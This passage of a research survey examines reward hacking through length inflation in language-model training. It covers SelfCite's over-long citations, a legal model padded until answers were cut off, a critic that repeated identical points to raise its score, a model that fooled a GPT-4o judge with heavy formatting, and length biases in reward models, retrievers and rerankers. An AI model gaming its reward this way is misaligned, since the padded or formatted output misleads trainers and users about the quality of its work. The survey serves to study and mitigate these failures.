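The reward for Cheng and colleagues' WeChat rewriter is harder to increase by padding. When users give up on a search and try again, their second query often shows what they meant by the first. The reward measures how closely the rewrite matches that second query and, once the match is close enough, adds a bonus based on how often people search for the rewrite's exact wording. A long list of possible meanings would be unlikely to earn that bonus, because hardly anyone types one. Cheng and colleagues did not report the length of their rewrites, so it is unknown whether the reward prevented length inflation in practice.

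## Length inflation in rewards for citing sources and in learned preferences

CoRe's rewriter increased its reward by adding guesses to a query. A model rewarded for citing sources, rather than for being cited, can do so by adding citations, and a model trained to please a judge can do so by adding text.

### Citing more sentences than necessary

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, worked with a model that answers questions about long documents and cites the sentences behind each statement. Every sentence in the document has a number, and a citation is a list of those numbers. Human checking is slow, so the researchers built a reward from the model's own probabilities. If r is the statement, C the whole document and E the cited sentences, then:

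reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

A good citation makes the first term high and the second low. The first term is high when the model would probably write the statement after reading only the cited sentences. The second is low when the model probably wouldn't write it after reading everything except those sentences.

The formula has no term for the number of sentences cited. Suppose two sentences in a document give the same date. If the model cites only one, the other is still in the remaining text, so the statement stays likely and the reward stays low. Citing both raises the reward. Each additional sentence that is even somewhat relevant to the statement tends to raise the first term and lower the second, even if a reader doesn't need it.

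The formula does not always reward longer citations, because an irrelevant sentence can distract the model and lower the reward. In one example from the paper, citing the three correct sentences scored 0.578. Replacing one of them with a wrong sentence lowered the score to 0.547, and citing five sentences, only one of them correct, scored 0.461.

The researchers first used the reward without training the model. The model generated ten citations for each statement, and a program selected the one with the highest reward. The program excluded citations longer than 384 tokens unless they were a single sentence. The researchers then trained the model to produce citations like the selected ones directly. In the table, recall, precision and F1 come from one set of questions, while citation length is averaged over five sets. F1 is high only when both recall and precision are high.

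| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 | Tokens per citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.8 | 77.9 | 64.1 | 83.5 |
| Longest of ten citations | 66.5 | 73.6 | 65.1 | 139.8 |
| Highest reward, 384-token limit | 67.2 | 81.0 | 68.8 | 93.4 |
| Highest reward, no limit | 67.9 | 79.3 | 68.1 | 121.9 |
| Training without length balancing | 64.4 | 62.9 | 60.5 | 152.9 |
| Training with length balancing | 69.4 | 82.3 | 71.5 | 105.7 |

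Always picking the longest citation achieved nearly the same recall as picking the one with the highest reward. The reward's real contribution was precision.

The researchers trained the model on pairs of answers with the same statements but different citations. The preferred answer had the highest-scoring citations, and the rejected one had the model's original citations. Because the preferred citations were slightly longer on average, the model could learn to cite more without learning what to cite, and it did. Citations nearly doubled in length, and F1 fell below that of the original model, although the same reward had improved citations when the researchers used it only to choose among candidates.

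Length balancing makes both answers cite the same number of sentences, so that the number is no longer a clue to which answer was preferred. If the rejected answer cites fewer sentences than the preferred one, a program adds random citations from within 5 to 10 sentences of the original ones. If it cites more, the program deletes some at random. The answers' citations then differ only in which sentences they cite.

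The random additions also give the model obvious mistakes to avoid, but that probably doesn't explain the improvement. In another experiment, the researchers trained the model to prefer its own citations over randomly shifted copies, and F1 fell to 41.6.

Balancing reduced the growth but didn't stop it. With 2,000 training examples, citations grew from 83.5 to 105.7 tokens. With 8,000, they reached 195.2 tokens and F1 dropped back to 64.4. Chuang and colleagues suggest that longer training overfits to biases in the pairs, because their method has no equivalent of the KL term. Balancing equalizes the number of sentences but not their length, so the preferred citations may still have contained more tokens.

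### Legal answers that ran out of room

SelfCite's reward favored length by accident. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, designed one that favored it on purpose, to see what happens when a model learns to sound like a lawyer. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward ignored whether the answer was right:

reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × words

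Each quantity is the number of standard deviations above or below the original model's average, with limits at −3 and 3.

On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 0.500 to 0.072, while the average response grew from 107 to 193 words. The prompt required a yes or no answer on the last line, in a set format. The share of responses with such a line fell from 0.900 to 0.109, which accounts for the entire drop in accuracy. Among responses that contained an answer, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 65.7%, but only about 35 of the trained model's responses contained one. In a smaller test on 84 questions, the trained model gave five answers and got one right. It is therefore unclear whether its legal reasoning changed.

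The missing answers are easier to explain. A cap limited every response to 256 tokens, but the length part of the reward kept rising until about 308 words, which don't fit in 256 tokens. Responses averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training. Since the answer came last, extra words pushed it past the cap, whereas CoRe's cap had let responses run on without penalty.

The model may also have learned not to commit to an answer, because a response without one scored just as well. Running the trained model with a higher cap would show which explanation is right. Sahoo and Shenk leave that test to future work.

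Length had the smallest weight in the formula and probably accounted for less than half of the increase in reward. The 308-word ceiling implies a standard deviation of about 67 words, so the 86 extra words added about 0.4 to the reward. The average reward in the second half of training was 1.02, compared with roughly zero for the original model. Most of the gain must have come from citations, which rose from 0.06 to 0.61 per response, and legal terms, which rose from 0.09 to 1.08. Adding citations and legal terms also makes responses longer, which may explain some of the growth in length.

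### Critiques that covered every possibility

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, encountered length inflation while trying to prevent a different shortcut. Their model writes critiques of two answers and picks the better one. A model can pick correctly by luck, and existing models often picked correctly despite writing poor critiques. The Alibaba team therefore added a reward for matching critiques that people had written about the same answers.

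The first version of this reward used recall, the share of the human critic's points that the model also made. The model learned to write an excessive number of critiques. Its training reward rose, but its results on benchmarks got worse. The team switched to F1, which also takes precision into account, meaning the share of the model's points that match a human one:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

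Suppose the human critic made two points. A model that makes two points and matches one scores 0.5 on precision, recall and F1. If it makes ten points and matches both, recall doubles to 1.0, but precision drops to 0.2 and F1 to 0.33, so rewarding F1 instead of recall would favor the shorter list.

F1 failed later in training, when the model began repeating identical critiques. Responses became very long and the reward for critiques kept rising, while the model got worse at picking the better answer. The paper doesn't explain why repetition raised the reward, but the scorer may have counted every copy. Suppose a model makes one matching point and one wrong one, then repeats the matching point eight more times. Counting every copy raises precision from 0.5 to 0.9. Recall stays at 0.5, so F1 rises from 0.5 to 0.64. The team then instructed the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first.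 Some of these runs also used a second model trained to predict the critique reward, which may have contributed to the problem.

Before training, the team tested several scoring methods on 49 critiques it had labeled by hand. The most accurate method used recall and gave 46 correct verdicts. The test used ordinary critiques, so it did not show how the score would respond to a model that had learned to exploit it. The paper gives no lengths or benchmark scores for the failed runs.

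### When an extra item can lower the score

A student project at Stanford in 2026 rewarded citations without causing this kind of growth. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer medical questions with references from memory. A program looked up each reference in two scholarly databases. Goyal's reward was:

reward = (valid − 2 × invalid) ÷ total − 0.1 × share of sentences without a citation

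An answer with no references scored −1.

The best version of the trained model invented 76.7% of its references, down from 85.5%. The number of verified references rose from 168 to 287 across 160 answers to 40 test questions, but the number of references per answer barely changed, from 7.24 to 7.70. Goyal also checked for sentences with four or more citations and found none before or after training.

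Dividing by the total number of references explains why stuffing answers with them didn't increase the reward. If an answer's n references have an average score of a, adding one that scores s changes the average by (s − a) ÷ (n + 1). The average rises only if the new reference scores above it. An answer with one valid and one invented reference scores −0.5, ignoring the small term for uncited sentences. Another invented reference lowers this to −1, while another valid one raises it to 0. If the reward were just a count of valid references, an extra reference could never lower it.

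Rewarding an average creates the opposite incentive, to leave things out. Goyal intended the score of −1 to discourage answers without references, but the trained model averaged −1.31, so it would have scored better by citing nothing. Under this formula, citing references scores better than citing none only when fewer than two thirds of them are invented. The model never stopped citing, perhaps because it almost always wrote references, so training had few answers without them to reward. The clean audit was therefore partly due to luck, as well as to the reward's design.

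Part of the audit also rests on very few answers: only about three had positive scores before training and four afterwards. Goyal points out that these answers cited an average of 2.5 references before training and 7.5 afterwards, which suggests that the model had stopped scoring well by citing little. The project used one random seed, and the program checked only whether a reference existed. On a question about cannabidiol and liver enzymes, the trained model cited better-known papers on anxiety and epilepsy instead of a relevant study.

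Other citation rewards also penalize bad additions. *DR Tulu* (2025) and *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) both combine an F1 score for how well the citations support each claim with a score for valid formatting. In DR Tulu, the format score is the share of citations that point to a snippet the model retrieved, so an invented citation lowers it. These rewards discourage extra citations more directly than extra claims. If the reward averages over claims, a model can raise its score by adding claims that are easy to support. *ATTRICITE* (2026) prevents extra citations by having the model name exactly one paper for each passage.

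The cases suggest that a reward encourages padding when the items a model is likely to add usually raise the score or leave it unchanged. In SelfCite, citations grew even though adding a distracting sentence could lower the score. A penalty in the formula doesn't help if the scorer can't detect the padding, as the repeated critiques showed. This evidence comes mostly from comparing systems that differ in many other ways. The switch from recall to F1 is the closest thing to a direct test.

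### Preferences that mostly measured length

In a learned preference reward, the value of an extra sentence depends on the examples the reward model learned from, not on an explicit formula. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how much of the improvement from such rewards came from longer responses. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human ratings of answers to general questions, Stack uses votes on technical answers, and RLCD contains conversations with model-generated preferences.

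Their method groups responses by length in 20-token ranges. It takes the difference in average reward before and after training within each group, then averages these differences, giving more weight to larger groups. The result is the gain in reward among responses of similar length. If training only made responses longer, this figure would be zero, however much the total reward rose.

| Dataset | Tokens before | Tokens after | Total reward gain | Gain at similar length | Share of total |
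|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

Stack's responses were already close to the length limit, so there was less to gain from making them longer. The WebGPT figure is somewhat uncertain because few responses from before and after training had similar lengths. In another run, with a stronger KL term that kept responses nearer their original length, the share for WebGPT was 15%, still a small part of the gain. The method also can't distinguish padding from useful detail.

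Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with one for reaching a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting models' responses to the original model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Models trained on the learned reward had won 58%, 58% and 63% of the time. The judges may have had a length bias of their own, but length alone didn't determine their preferences. On WebGPT, choosing the longest of eight responses from the original model produced longer text than the length reward did, yet won only 48% of comparisons.

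The same problem occurs in much shorter text. In *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences*, Hegde, Mahfuz and colleagues at Qualcomm (2025) trained a small model to describe sounds in a single sentence, using a reward learned from people's choices between captions. Excess length was the main form of reward hacking in their first experiments, so they added a length penalty. They give no figures for training without the penalty.

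Even with the penalty, the reward model overestimated the improvement. On the company's own recordings, it rated the new captions better in 64.5% of ordinary cases and 69.9% of difficult ones, while people preferred them in 53.4% and 59.1%.

### Training judges on pairs of equal length

If the reward model learns its length bias from the preference data, changing the data should help. Singhal and colleagues balanced each dataset so that the preferred answer was longer about as often as it was shorter. On WebGPT, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.72 to −0.13. But the reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, where chance is 50%, so the model trained on balanced data had learned very little. On RLCD, balancing only reduced the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62.

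Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, created new pairs instead of rebalancing the existing ones. They started with 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer and had a language model rewrite the answers in two ways. The first kind of rewrite kept the meaning but changed the length, for example by adding or removing filler. The second kept the length but made the content worse by removing details or changing facts.

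The researchers used the meaning-preserving rewrites to test for length bias. If a reward model scores long answer A above short answer B, but scores B higher once A has been cut to B's length, its original choice probably depended on length. A reference reward model showed this bias on 47% of the pairs. The figure would probably be lower for preference data in general, because the researchers had selected pairs in which the longer answer won.

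They then trained reward models on the pairs that had failed the test. Some examples taught the model to prefer B to the shortened A, and the others taught it to prefer an original answer to a worse one of the same length. The preference for B came from the reference model's changed verdict rather than from a person, so any other mistakes in that verdict also went into the training data.

Kim and colleagues tested the retrained reward model on pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. An ordinary reward model agreed with people only 24.9% of the time. The retrained model agreed 49.3% of the time, so it no longer favoured long answers, but it picked the answer people preferred only about as often as chance.

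A chat model trained with the new reward nevertheless improved. Its responses were 45% shorter than those of a model trained with the ordinary reward, and it won 32.6% of comparisons with a stronger model, up from 28.5%. A model trained with ODIN, another method for reducing length bias, wrote even shorter responses and won only 11.3%, so brevity alone doesn't explain the improvement. It is still unclear how a reward model that did no better than chance on the hardest pairs produced a better chat model.

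A model can still exploit other surface features when answer lengths are matched. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a model whose accuracy, as scored by a GPT-4o judge, rose from about 5% to 95% after it began using many headings, bullet points and bold text. Only 6.7% of the answers that the judge marked correct contained the reference answer.

### What judges prefer when answers have citations

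Judges who compare answers with citations could reward longer text, more citations or both. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, separated the two effects statistically in 12,249 comparisons from SciArena and 169 from ResearchQA, both collections of answers to scientific questions. They estimated how an answer's chance of winning changes when it has more citations than an equally long rival, and when it is longer than a rival with the same number of citations.

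People preferred answers with fewer citations. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference in citation count lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points on SciArena and 6.5 on ResearchQA. But spreading citations over more sources raised the chance by 1.8 points on SciArena and 11.7 on ResearchQA.

Length had no clear effect on people's choices in SciArena, but in ResearchQA an increase of one standard deviation in length raised an answer's chance of winning by 21.4 points. Three of the four AI judges also favored longer answers in ResearchQA, by 5.9 to 11.2 points. The exception was Skywork, the only one of the four trained specifically as a reward model. Telling the judges not to favor length changed at most 3% of their decisions.

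None of the AI judges clearly preferred more citations in either collection, and Skywork clearly preferred fewer on SciArena. A reward model that learned from these choices would therefore be unlikely to encourage citation stuffing, but it could still encourage longer answers. These correlations come from answers that nobody had optimized against the judges, and Hou and colleagues did not train a model on them.

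## When longer text wins and when it does not

A judge that compares two chat answers is given both in full. In search, a text usually has to pass several scorers before it is cited. A retriever finds candidate pages in a large collection, a reranker may reorder them, and a selector picks which ones to cite. These scorers respond to length differently and score different texts. Retrievers and rerankers mostly score pages or passages from them, while Smirnov's selector was given only titles, addresses and snippets. A result about 2,000-word pages is therefore weak evidence about whether a 60-word snippet beats a 30-word one.

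### How extra words can raise a score

A longer text has more chances to match the query. BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, gives a text credit for every query word it contains, but reduces the credit as the text gets longer. For a query word that appears f times in a text of L words:

credit = weight × f × (k + 1) ÷ (f + k × (1 − b + b × L ÷ average L))

Rare words have a higher weight, and k and b are settings, often about 1.2 and 0.75. Suppose texts average 30 words and every query word has a weight of 1. A 30-word text that contains two of the query words once each scores 2.0. If its owner adds 30 words that match nothing, the score falls to 1.42. If those 30 words include a third query word, the score rises to 2.13. Under this formula, extra words raise the score only when they add enough new matches to make up for their length. CoRe's rewriter benefited from a related effect,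 because its added clauses shared words with more of the clicked videos.

How well a page matches the question also matters in commercial AI search. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, collected 143,249 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity to 651 questions about home internet service in the United States. They compared how well each page matched the questions for which it was cited and the questions for which it was not. The page matched the questions for which it was cited better in 88% of comparisons. Each comparison involves only one page, so its length can't explain the difference.

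A longer page can match more questions, but that seems to help only a little. Chen and Koudas's statistical model explained 4.9% of the variation in citations within a website, and 5.9% after they added the number of questions each page strongly matched.

Extra words can also give a selector more reasons to choose a result, such as a price or a technical specification. The largest controlled test of such reasons is the two-source experiment by Vishwakarma and colleagues, who ran 252,000 trials on six models and tested 18 factors one at a time. They held length nearly equal and did not test it as a factor.

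| Difference between the two reviews | Odds of citing the first kind first, lowest to highest across models |
|---|---|
| Contains key query terms or lacks them | 6 to 40 |
| Gives technical specifications or omits them | 9 to over 10,000 |
| Covers the subject in depth or superficially | 4 to over 10,000 |
| Uses confident or hedged wording | 3 to 754 |
| Has a neutral or promotional tone | 1.3 to 362 |
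| Has organized sections or dense paragraphs | 0.8 to 1.7 |

Odds of 6 mean that the model cited the better review first about six times for every time it cited the other. The very large odds mean only that a model almost always made the same choice. The first four factors had statistically reliable effects in at least four of the six models. Tone had a reliable effect in only two or three models, and layout had no consistent effect.

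Among reviews of equal length, the winning reviews had more of what was requested in the query. Reviews full of hedges tended to lose, which is a small piece of evidence against padding, because hedges take up space without giving a shopper any information. One hedged review claimed that a robot vacuum "might possibly deliver cleaning with what could be around 30,000 Pa suction".

Adding facts usually makes a text longer. Ramakrishna and Andreopoulos (2026), in *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization*, built a program that looks for related topics a page leaves out and has a language model add a clause or sentence about each. They tested the edited pages in fixed sets of five, so retrieval did not affect the results. The edited page was cited for 72.6% of queries, compared with 65.7% for the original, and it gained citations more than twice as often as it lost them. They report no comparison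 with pages lengthened by the same amount without new information, so the gain could come from the facts, the length or the language model's phrasing.

### A choice among rivals

A selector with a fixed number of citations to give has to compare results with one another. A common way to model such a choice is the softmax function, which turns scores into chances:

chance of result i = exp(score of i) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all results

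Suppose seven snippets have the same score, so each has a chance of 1 in 7, or about 14%. One site owner lengthens a snippet, and its score goes up by 1. Since exp(1) is about 2.72, its chance becomes 2.72 ÷ (2.72 + 6), or 31%. The other six snippets, though unchanged, fall to 11.5% each. If the other six owners do the same, every chance returns to 14%.

| Snippets with a raised score | Chance of each raised snippet | Chance of each unchanged snippet |
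|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 14.3% |
| 1 | 31.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| 6 | 15.7% | 5.8% |
| 7 | 14.3% | – |

If each owner needed 30 extra words to raise the score, the selector now has to read 210 more words, and each snippet has the same chance of being chosen as before. No owner has a reason to cut back first, since the only short snippet on the list would have a 5.8% chance of being chosen.

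The same reasoning applies to a selector that cites three results. If it makes three such choices without repeats, each of the seven equal snippets has a 43% chance of being cited. Raising one snippet's score by 1 lifts its chance to 73%.

Smirnov changed one snippet in each list and left its rivals alone, so the training reward measured a rewritten snippet's advantage over snippets that nobody had optimized. That advantage would shrink if the rivals' owners used the same rewriter, even if the selector had a strong length bias.

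The softmax is a simplification because it assumes that the odds between any two results don't depend on which other results are on the list. Chen and Koudas tested something close to this assumption by asking the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini to rank products from written profiles. They fitted one score per product to each model's choices between pairs. Those scores predicted the order of 82% of pairs in the ChatGPT model's full rankings of six products, and 77% in the Gemini model's. Adding or removing a product changed a ranking only slightly more than repeating the same question did.

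Relative scores therefore describe these choices fairly well, at least for products, though citations may work differently. The simple softmax also leaves out list order, and changing that order affected the product rankings more than any other change the researchers made.

### Retrievers that score short passages higher

Padding can hurt a page before any selector sees it. Many search systems use a dense retriever, which converts the query and each passage into lists of numbers called embeddings, then scores each passage by how similar its embedding is to the query's. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested how length affects that score in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*. They used 250 questions, such as "What series is Lost Verizon part of?", each answered by one sentence in a document. They scored that sentence both alone and followed by the rest of the document, from which they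 had removed any further mention of the question's subject.

The retrievers consistently scored the single sentence higher, although both texts contained the answer in the same place. The researchers' explanation is that an embedding has to compress the whole passage, so unrelated text dilutes the useful part. This is easiest to see in retrievers that average over the words of a passage. Suppose the 20 words of the answering sentence have an average similarity to the query of 0.8, and 60 words on other subjects have an average of 0.1. The sentence alone scores 0.8, while the full passage scores (20 × 0.8 + 60 × 0.1) ÷ 80, or about 0.28. Real embeddings are more complicated because each word's numbers depend on the words around it. Retrievers that use a single summary position instead of an average showed the same bias.

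The effect of added text depends on its content. When Fayyaz and colleagues replaced two neutral sentences in a document with two that repeated the name in the question, the document's score went up. In a separate analysis, scores rose with repetition and fell with document length. A rewriter trained against a dense retriever might therefore learn to write short, repetitive text instead of long text, which would be reward hacking without length inflation.

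In the most extreme test, one text consisted of the name repeated twice and a sentence that mentioned it without answering the question. The other contained the answer, with four unrelated sentences before it and four after. All eight retrieval models scored the text without the answer higher in at least 92% of cases. That text combined brevity, repetition and an early mention of the name, so the test doesn't measure how much each contributed. The main length test is also limited, because it compared one sentence with a whole document, a much larger difference than a rewriter would make by adding a few phrases.

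Length is also easy to confuse with style. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi et al., 2026) studies retrievers that rank passages written by language models above human-written passages with the same meaning. The machine-written passages were often shorter, so brevity might have explained the preference. The researchers lengthened these passages without changing their meaning, and retrievers trained on labeled search results still ranked them higher, although the added length changed the size of the preference.

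Huang and colleagues trace the preference to the training data, in which passages labeled as relevant tend to have more predictable wording, as machine-written text does. A rewriter is also a language model, so its output could benefit from this style regardless of length. If the output also grew longer during the rewriter's training, an observer might attribute the gain to length.

These results concern the text that a search engine uses to find pages, so they apply to a site owner who pads the page itself. They do not apply directly to Smirnov's experiment, where the rewriter changed snippets after the search engine had chosen the results. Chen and Koudas sent their questions again through the services' APIs to see what ChatGPT retrieved. It consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three, and all 22,315 of its citations went to pages its own searches had returned. A page that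 padding pushes out of those search results has no chance of being cited, however well it might have done with the selector.

### Rerankers that add up attention

Some rerankers have the opposite problem and can favor long documents. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (Tran, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies rerankers that give a language model a query and all the candidate documents at once. They measure attention, which is how strongly the model draws on each word of a document when it processes the query. A document's score is the sum of the attention to all its words, so a long document can score high even if each word receives very little.

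Suppose a relevant document has 100 words that receive 0.0004 units of attention each, for a total of 0.04. An irrelevant document has 600 words that receive 0.0001 each, for a total of 0.06, so it ranks higher. The usual correction is to run the model again with a meaningless query such as "N/A" and subtract the attention each document receives from that query. If that is 0.00008 per word, the relevant document's score falls to 0.032 and the irrelevant one's to 0.012.

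Tran and colleagues tested this problem on more than 4,000 cases from BEIR, a standard collection of search tasks. In each case, the relevant document was at most a fifth as long as the longest irrelevant one. They compared rerankers that use all of a language model's attention heads, the parallel units that calculate attention, with two rerankers that use only eight. The table shows how often each reranker scored the short relevant document higher than the long irrelevant one.

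| Heads used | Mistral, uncorrected | Mistral, corrected | Llama, uncorrected | Llama, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 27% | 57% | 31% | 59% |
| Eight that attend most to relevant documents | 50% | 68% | 57% | 68% |
| Eight that best separate relevant from irrelevant documents | 56% | 72% | 58% | 69% |

With all heads and no correction, the long irrelevant document ranked above the relevant one about 70% of the time. The correction roughly doubled how often the relevant document ranked higher, which is good evidence that the original scores depended partly on length. But the correction also removes attention to punctuation and other uninformative text, so length may not account for the whole change. The best version still ranked the long irrelevant document higher in 28% of cases, though some of those documents may have been hard to reject for reasons other than length.

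The retriever and reranker examples combine the evidence from individual words differently. Adding a weakly relevant word lowers an average but raises a sum, so the same padding could push a page down in one system and up in another. A length bias in one scorer therefore doesn't reliably predict the bias in another. A selector that writes out its choices, as Smirnov's did, has no such simple formula, so only a test can show how it responds to padding.

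### What longer snippets do for people

Some length inflation would be useful if longer snippets helped people choose better results. In a desktop experiment, 53 participants saw titles alone or with one, two or four snippets, and most preferred the longer summaries. But preferring a longer summary doesn't mean searching better with it, and on phones the extra text has a clear drawback.

Kim, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *What snippet size is needed in mobile web search?*, compared snippets of one line, two to three lines, and six or more lines on a mobile screen. Participants looking for information were slower with the longest snippets and no more accurate. They spent more time reading and scrolled more often and further. The researchers recommend two to three lines.

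A later eye-tracking experiment, *The influence of snippet length on user behavior in mobile web search* (Sachse, 2019), suggests that the best length depends on the task. It compared snippets of one, three and five lines. Five lines worked better than three when people wanted to reach a particular website, but worse when they wanted information about a subject. One line was too short for both tasks. Both mobile studies found that longer snippets did not help with the informational searches that most resemble the questions people ask an AI overview.

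The snippets in these studies were ordinary extracts, not text from a model trained to win citations. Padding would presumably do worse, since it adds reading time without the information that made some longer extracts useful. A citation reward doesn't account for this reading time because the selector, not a person, reads the snippet. A person who sees the same results page has to spend time on the extra lines, unless the search engine cuts the snippet short.

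### Page length in commercial AI search

Two large studies from 2026 examine whether longer pages get more citations, and at first they appear to disagree. Moore and Dunne (2026), in *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?*, analyzed about two million citations from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Google's AI overviews. They report a small but statistically highly significant positive association with page length. Chen and Koudas (2026) found no reliable association.

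Both studies compare pages within the same website. This matters because a famous site may have long pages and many citations without one causing the other. Both also use the same outcome, the base-2 logarithm of 1 plus the number of citations. A coefficient β on that scale converts to a percentage as follows:

change in citations per standard deviation of length = 100 × (2^β − 1)

Moore and Dunne's figure of +0.13 means about 9% more citations for a page one standard deviation longer than another. But the full results table in their appendix gives +0.036 for page length, which is not statistically significant. They also fitted the model separately to citations from two periods, and got +0.004 for those before April 2026 and +0.060 for those from April.

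| Estimate | Change in citations per standard deviation of page length |
|---|---|
| Moore and Dunne, text of the paper | +9.4% |
| Moore and Dunne, full table | +2.5% (95% interval −1.0% to +6.2%) |
| Moore and Dunne, before April 2026 | +0.3% |
| Moore and Dunne, April 2026 | +4.2% |
| Chen and Koudas, all pages about home internet | +0.9% |
| Chen and Koudas, pages of internet providers | +2.9% |
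| Chen and Koudas, pages of third parties | −3.0% |
| Chen and Koudas, all pages about business software | +2.2% |

The 9% figure is the outlier, and Moore and Dunne don't explain why it differs from their own table. Apart from that figure, both studies found little or no association between page length and citations once other features were held constant. In both, citations were most strongly associated with how well a page matched the questions people asked.

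The agreement comes from separate data. Moore and Dunne's citation data cover nineteen business-software companies and end in April 2026. Chen and Koudas collected theirs on their own platform between June 24 and September 21. The methods are less independent, because both teams apply nearly the same five statistical tests before accepting a result. Chen and Koudas's estimate for page length passed only one of them.

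Both teams also have commercial connections. Moore and Dunne work at Discovered Labs, whose platform measures how often AI products cite its clients, and they used those clients' data. Chen and Koudas are at the University of Toronto, but they wrote their questions for organizations that use their platform, including an internet provider. They thank the company ktau.ai for help with the data and do not name a funder. Neither connection gives the researchers an obvious reason to favor long or short pages. Both teams also conclude that popular advice, such as adding blocks of frequently asked questions, does little when they compare pages on the same website.

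Lengthening a page could still affect its citations despite the near-zero association. Both models hold constant how well the page matches the questions, so if extra words improve the match, any resulting gain is attributed to the match rather than to length. One of Moore and Dunne's simpler models avoids this problem by using word count alone. It doesn't compare pages within a website, and it explains only 0.4% of the variation in citations. Both studies leave out pages with fewer than two citations, so they can't show whether more text would get a page its first one.

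Chen and Koudas also studied which pages ChatGPT cites from those it has retrieved. Among pages at the same rank, a page one standard deviation longer had 41% lower odds of being cited. ChatGPT cited 12.2% of the pages it ranked between sixth and tenth, and 41% lower odds would reduce that to about 8%.

This is the clearest sign in either study that length can count against a page, and it appears at the same stage where Smirnov's longer snippets won. Both results can be true, because a standard deviation of page length is probably hundreds or thousands of words. Adding that much text to a page may make the useful passage harder to find, whereas a snippet that grows from 30 words to 60 may just gain a price. The pages also differed in ways the researchers did not measure.

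### Getting cited and filling more of the answer

Some of the evidence that seems to favor long pages is about pages that have already been cited. In *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, Zhang, He and Yao (2026) distinguish between selection, when an AI product cites a page, and absorption, when the page's content shapes the answer. They scored 18,151 cited pages for influence on the answers. The top quarter averaged 1,943 words, compared with 170 for the bottom quarter.

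All of these pages already had citations, so the comparison can't show that long pages are more likely to get one. The influence score also gives long pages a built-in advantage:

influence = 0.20 × repeated citation + 0.15 × early citation + 0.20 × share of paragraphs citing the page + 0.25 × word similarity + 0.20 × phrase overlap

The last two parts of the score compare the page's wording with the answer's. A longer page has more phrases that might also appear in the answer, even if the model took them from somewhere else. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating the parts of the score as causes of it, and they present the word counts only as a description.

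The pages in the top quarter were also more relevant. A language model rated their relevance at 3.5 on average, compared with 1.9 for the bottom quarter, and relevance correlated more strongly with influence than any other feature outside the score. The AI product could also explain part of the gap. The median influence score was 0.26 for pages cited by ChatGPT, but only 0.05 for Google and 0.03 for Perplexity. If the quarters combine all three products, as they appear to, the top one must contain a large share of ChatGPT's citations. If the products cite pages of different lengths, that difference would then look like an effect of length.

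An experiment can separate these possibilities by changing one page and keeping everything else the same. Selvam and Ghosh did this with the text of web pages that GPT-5.4 had already retrieved. For each of 113 pages, a language model wrote two versions with the same facts, one in continuous prose and the other with headings, short paragraphs, and lists or tables. The structured versions were 1.5 words shorter on average, so length could not have given them an advantage.

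The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer (95% interval 0.20 to 0.84). The total number of citations in the answer did not increase, and a competing page that supported the same fact lost almost no citations. The effect on whether the page was cited at all was inconclusive. The estimate was 4.5 percentage points in favor of the structured version, but the interval ran from −1.4 to +10.4, and the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 8.5 points or more.

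Layout may not be the whole explanation, because the two versions also differed somewhat in wording. When Selvam and Ghosh kept the wording identical and only put each sentence on its own line, the results were unstable. Vishwakarma and colleagues found little effect from formatting, but they recorded only which source came first, not how many times the model cited it.

Smirnov's reward was yes or no, so the inconclusive estimate is the relevant one for that experiment. A reward that counted citations could rise if a rewriter added headings without making the text longer.

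Visibility scores are different again. Besides Word Count, a source's share of the answer, Aggarwal and colleagues use the version that gives more weight to early sentences:

position-adjusted score = sum of (words in each sentence citing the source × e^(−position ÷ number of sentences)) ÷ words in the answer

In an answer of five 20-word sentences, a source that supports only the first sentence and a source that supports only the last both have a Word Count score of 20%. With the sentences numbered from 1, the position-adjusted scores are 20 × 0.82 ÷ 100, or 16%, for the first source and 20 × 0.37 ÷ 100, or 7%, for the second. Like Word Count, this score ignores the length of the sources.

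If the owner of the first source doubles its length and the answer stays the same, its score is still 16%. If the model also cites that source in the second sentence, the source's Word Count score doubles to 40%, even if the source has become shorter. The scores are also shares, so they can stay the same when the answer gets longer. A source with 40 words of credit in a 100-word answer has the same Word Count score as one with 60 words in a 150-word answer. To detect length inflation in a rewriter trained on these scores, researchers have to separately count the words it writes.

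## How length penalties work and how they fail

The usual remedy for length inflation is a length penalty. How it behaves depends largely on how quickly it grows with each extra word and on whether the training program subtracts it from the main reward or multiplies the reward by it.

### Soft limits

*DAPO* introduced its soft limit for models that write long solutions to mathematics problems. A length cap can cut off a solution before it reaches the answer, and the training program then marks it wrong even if the reasoning was sound. The soft limit starts lowering the score earlier. If L is the length of the solution, M the cap and B the width of a buffer below the cap:

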